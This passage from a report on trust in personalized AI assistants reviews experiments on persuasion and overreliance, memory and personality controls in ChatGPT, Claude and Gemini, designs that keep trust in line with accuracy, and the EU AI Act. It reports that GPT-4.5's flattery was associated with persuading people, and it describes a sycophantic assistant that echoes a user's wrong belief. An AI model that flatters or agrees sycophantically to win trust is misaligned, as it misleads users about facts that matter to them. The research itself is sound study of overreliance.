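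Being right also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high and then fall, rather than build from a low level.

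Better arguments could explain much of the AI's advantage over the human advisers, so this result doesn't show that people prefer an AI's advice to that of a knowledgeable person. The human advisers had no special expertise, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had originally given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and their reasoning was often poor even when their answer was right. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". In the third experiment, only 17% of students switched when they saw only the AI's answer, compared with 42% after a conversation.

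### Flattery

The researchers had another AI model label the 3,563 conversations from all four experiments to find out which tactics worked. Of the tactics they studied, flattery (compliments on the person's intelligence or reasoning) was most associated with success. If the AI's first message contained flattery, the odds that it would persuade the person were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the person's opening message such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. That would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to 71%.

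The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An AI may be more likely to compliment people who already seem receptive. Flattery wasn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 persuaded most people on the same questions, though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

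### Personal advice seldom comes with an answer

Neither the flight experiments nor those by Jones and colleagues tested the effect of personalization. In every group, GPT-4.5 could refer to its earlier conversations with the same student, so the results don't show what difference this made. Any conclusion about personalized assistants from these experiments is therefore an inference.

If an assistant gives a traveller the wrong passport rule, the traveller will probably find out at the airport. Someone who asks whether to leave a job or forgive a brother may never learn whether the advice was good. The results can take months and have many causes, and they can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. These are also the questions where knowing the user helps an assistant most. If trust falls only when people learn that an answer was wrong, misplaced trust will be hardest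 to correct on these same questions.

Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

There are also reasons to doubt the inference. People can judge the reasons for advice without knowing how it will turn out. Akbulut and colleagues describe another experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. A user also knows her own life well enough to notice when an assistant is wrong about it. However, an assistant that is right about her life may seem more competent than it is, as the personality test did to Forer's students. There may also be little extra trust to correct, since the two long trials found that a memory did little to raise people's opinion of a chatbot.

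To test the inference, an experimenter could randomly give people a personalized or an ordinary assistant for several weeks, and randomly tell half of each group the correct answers. The questions would need known answers that depend on the user's circumstances, such as which entry rules apply to her nationality, so that the personalized assistant had something to work with. Both assistants would make the same planted errors. The result of interest is:

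(personalized − ordinary, without feedback) − (personalized − ordinary, with feedback)

Each term is the share of people who follow a wrong answer. Suppose personalization raises this share from 40% to 50% without feedback and leaves it at 20% with feedback. The result is then 10 percentage points. If each person saw one wrong answer, the experiment would need about 640 people in each of the four groups, roughly 2,500 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce that number.

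## Designing personalization that keeps trust in line with accuracy

Users often miss an assistant's errors, so companies that want trust to match accuracy can't leave all the checking to them. The main chatbots already let people inspect or turn off many of their personalization features. Researchers have also tested ways to make people rely on AI more selectively, but mostly with quiz questions and puzzles rather than personalized chatbots.

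### What the main assistants offer

ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all accept instructions that apply to every conversation. Users can also set up assistants for particular purposes, which OpenAI calls GPTs and Google calls Gems. Claude has projects with their own instructions and memory.

ChatGPT users can keep the default style or choose one of six personalities, such as Friendly or Cynical. They can also turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis up or down. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes these adjustments as changing the "vibe" while keeping the same capabilities.

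OpenAI states that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates, but its own examples suggest that style and content are hard to separate. Asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT begins "Technically… maybe" with the default personality and says "not really" with the Candid one. When asked whether ants farm fungi, only the Quirky answer of the seven adds that they were doing so while dinosaurs were alive. Someone who picks a personality for fun may therefore get different claims, and each extra claim could be wrong.

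The assistants differ more in what they remember. ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*). Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, but by default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion (Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). A user who wants Claude to remember a food allergy has to change that setting (Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*).

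Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. It lets Gemini use information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, and it is off until the user connects those apps (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Google lists the feature as rolling out worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria (*Personal Intelligence*).

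The table compares the controls that matter most for checking an answer:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can review | A summary of memories, which they can correct | A list of topics, each of which they can edit or delete | Past chats, instructions and connected apps |
| How a reply shows its personal sources | A "Sources" list | Links to past chats | An explanation, though not always |
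| How to get an answer without memories | Start an unpersonalized temporary chat | Pause memory in settings | Switch personalization off for one chat, or regenerate the reply |

These controls have gaps. OpenAI warns that the summary can leave things out and that the list of sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. Google has labelled replies that draw on saved details "Your saved info", but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label occasionally appears by mistake. Deleting a ChatGPT or Claude conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memories that came from it. If the traveller deletes the chat in which she said three months' validity was enough, her assistant may still have a note of that claim.

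### What the companies say about errors

All three companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI says "Confidence isn't reliability" and recommends treating answers as a first draft (*Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*). Anthropic advises against using Claude as a "singular source of truth" and recommends scrutinizing high-stakes advice (*Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*).

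Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes "tunnel vision", in which Gemini relies too heavily on something it has inferred about the user. For example, a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia might get an itinerary built around coffee shops. Or Gemini might infer from a ticket receipt that a user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a gift for their brother. It can also miss corrections, and suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak.

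Users can often spot these errors because they concern their own lives. Venkatachary's list omits the harder case to notice, where a user's mistaken belief changes an answer about the world. The companies' warnings also don't include how often personalized answers are wrong, so users can't judge from them how careful to be.

### Adapting to how much the user trusts the AI

Instead of giving a general warning, an AI system can step in only when someone seems to trust it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this approach in the study that found doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. Doctors did the same diagnosis task, members of the public answered two-option science questions, and both groups rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each question.

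When users' trust fell below 5, the adaptive version added a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. At these moments, people rejected 13–31% less of the AI's correct advice, depending on the task, than people who got no explanations. When trust rose above 8, another version gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, and people followed 10–23% less of the AI's wrong advice. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

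Always showing the doctors supporting explanations made their decisions less accurate, perhaps because the explanations also made wrong diagnoses sound convincing.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with two groups of 30 people:

| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
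| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These percentages cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The groups are also hard to compare, because an intervention can change who has low or high trust later on. If an explanation restores someone's trust, their next answers no longer count as low-trust ones, and the people who still have low trust may differ from those in the other group. Results for all disagreements were mostly in the same direction but smaller, and the researchers didn't test whether they were statistically significant.

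The method also responds to the level of trust, not to whether the AI deserves it. On a two-option question where the user and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. The effect of a counterargument is then:

change in correct decisions = share of advice that is wrong × fall in following wrong advice − share that is right × fall in following right advice

Suppose counterarguments make people follow wrong advice 14 percentage points less often and right advice 4 points less often. If the AI is right in 71% of disagreements, the share of correct decisions in those cases rises by 1.2 points (0.29 × 14 − 0.71 × 4). If it is right in 95% of them, the share falls by 3.1 points. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user.

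A chatbot would also need to know how much its user trusts it, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from what happened during the session, such as how accurate the AI had recently been. The best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at 0.51, and none of the methods detected very low or very high trust well.

### Testing users with wrong advice

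Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, deliberately giving people wrong advice to see whether they followed it. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines for fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles. An AI recommended a medicine either before or after they gave a first answer, and sometimes gave no help.

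In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers included "probe questions" on which the AI's advice was always wrong. They split people into the half that followed bad advice more often (overreliers) and the half that followed it less. Two probe questions were enough to put 92% of people in the correct half, and personality traits and response times didn't improve the prediction. The researchers seem to have counted the probe questions themselves when measuring how often each person followed bad advice, which would inflate the 92% somewhat.

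The second experiment, with 526 people, used two probe questions to choose what help each person got. Overreliers saw advice only when the AI was "certain". Everyone else almost always saw advice first, except on easy questions where the AI was certain, which they had to answer before seeing it. Other groups got the policy meant for the opposite type of person, advice first every time, or a random mix. The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI's own accuracy, in percentage points:

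| Help given | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Meant for the opposite type | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Matching the help to the person improved overreliers' scores but had no significant effect overall. It may also have made the careful people less careful. In the second half of the session, they followed 41% of the AI's wrong advice with matched help, compared with 18% with random help. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who get a mix of help for longer learn to verify advice, though this analysis was exploratory.

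The benefit to overreliers also depended on the researchers' unrealistic assumption that the AI was uncertain whenever its advice was wrong. This meant the system withheld the advice that would have misled overreliers. A real assistant can be confidently wrong about a passport rule, and a system that hides only uncertain answers would still show that answer.

Probe questions would also be awkward in a real chatbot because false advice could do harm. Nobody told the participants during the session which advice was wrong, but this was harmless because the patients were imaginary. A company that tested the traveller with a false entry rule would have to correct it before she booked anything, and she might then trust the assistant less than its accuracy justified.

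### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that its users have to think, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

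A pause can have a similar effect. When Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer, people followed wrong advice less often. People with low trust saw the words "AI is thinking" for ten seconds, although no extra thinking was taking place. This was another sham feature, and it didn't make them use the AI's advice better.

The time this adds depends on how often the assistant interrupts. A ten-second interruption adds more than eight minutes a day if it comes with each of 50 questions, but only 20 seconds if it comes with just the two that involve money or health. An assistant could ask the user for a first answer only on questions where a mistake would be serious, but it would then have to recognize them.

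In these cognitive forcing experiments, the AI's advice didn't depend on the person's first answer, but a chatbot's advice can. If the traveller types that she thinks three months is enough, a sycophantic assistant may agree and leave her more confident. She can avoid this by writing her guess where the model can't read it, or the company could keep her first answer out of the prompt and memory until the model has replied.

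### Four changes to personalized assistants

Some other changes would deal with personalization directly. Two already exist in products, but the trials of personalized assistants didn't test whether either helps people reject wrong answers:

| Change | Status | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the facts before applying the style | Proposal | Corrections that reduce memory-induced errors in models |
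| Show which memories shaped a reply | Available, but effect on reliance untested | Companies' warnings that the labels can be incomplete or wrong |
| Offer an answer without the profile | Available, but effect on reliance untested | Experiments that ask models questions with and without a profile |
| Report a track record | Proposal | Experiments in which people learned whether advice was right |

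To keep style separate from facts, the system would first answer a factual question without the user's personality settings, then rewrite the answer in her preferred style. This should prevent a playful style from influencing the choice of answer, though the rewrite could still add an error or drop a caveat. The first step would also need relevant facts about the user, such as a traveller's nationality.

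Showing which memories shaped a reply could help her catch the three-month error. If the assistant noted that the figure came from her own message, she would know it hadn't confirmed the figure. But a list of sources might make the answer look well researched, and she might take a missing label to mean her profile had played no part. An experiment would need to include replies with missing labels, because real products will sometimes produce them.

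Google already offers a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a reply. If the two versions differ on a fact, the user knows to look it up. The unpersonalized version isn't always better, since it may not account for the user's nationality.

Comparing the two versions also can't reveal errors they share. In the invented example of a generic assistant that is 80% accurate and a personalized one that is 76% accurate, suppose that both give the same wrong answers to 20 of 100 questions and the personalized assistant gets four more wrong. A user who compared every answer would have a chance to catch those four errors, but not the other 20, because the answers would match.

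A track record would show people how often an assistant is right, which the companies' warnings leave out. It would need to be specific to a topic and based on many questions. If an assistant is right on 16 of 20 travel questions, its accuracy on travel could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it is right on 320 of 400, the range narrows to about 76–84%.

Few users will check 400 travel answers, so a company could run a set of questions with known answers through its model twice, with and without a user's profile, and show the user both scores. The difference between them would measure how the profile affects the assistant's accuracy. The test would also use computing power and raise privacy questions, and a high score might encourage the user to stop checking answers.

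### Who gains from trust

Higher trust can help users. Giving people a little control over a forecasting model led them to use it, and its forecasts were better than their own judgment. Some people may likewise need to make a chatbot feel familiar before they benefit from it.

Companies have their own reasons to want users to trust a personalized AI. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for people who use it at work, says that customizing "helps you build trust in ChatGPT’s outputs". That is good if the user's instructions make the answers more accurate. But the instructions the guide describes concern tone, level of detail and areas of focus, and an answer isn't more likely to be right because it sounds more like the user.

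Attachment can also keep customers from leaving, particularly if they would have to teach another assistant everything again. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other assistants, which makes it easier for customers to leave Claude and for Anthropic to win customers from competitors.

User ratings are a poor guide to which features keep trust in line with accuracy, because people dislike some of the designs that protect them from bad advice. Google asks users to give overpersonalized replies a thumbs down, but users can only report the errors they notice.

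But companies don't always gain from overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason note that the maker of an assistant for doctors might worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because it could be liable for the results. They also warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people. If a company could tell when the traveller's trust was high, it could use that moment to suggest checking the embassy's website, or to recommend a hotel that pays it commission.

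### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone qualifies for credit. The requirements don't cover an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about passports or recipes, however personalized it is.

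These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even where Article 14 applies, making people aware of automation bias may not be enough. In the flight experiments, teaching students about this bias beforehand reduced only one of the two kinds of error.
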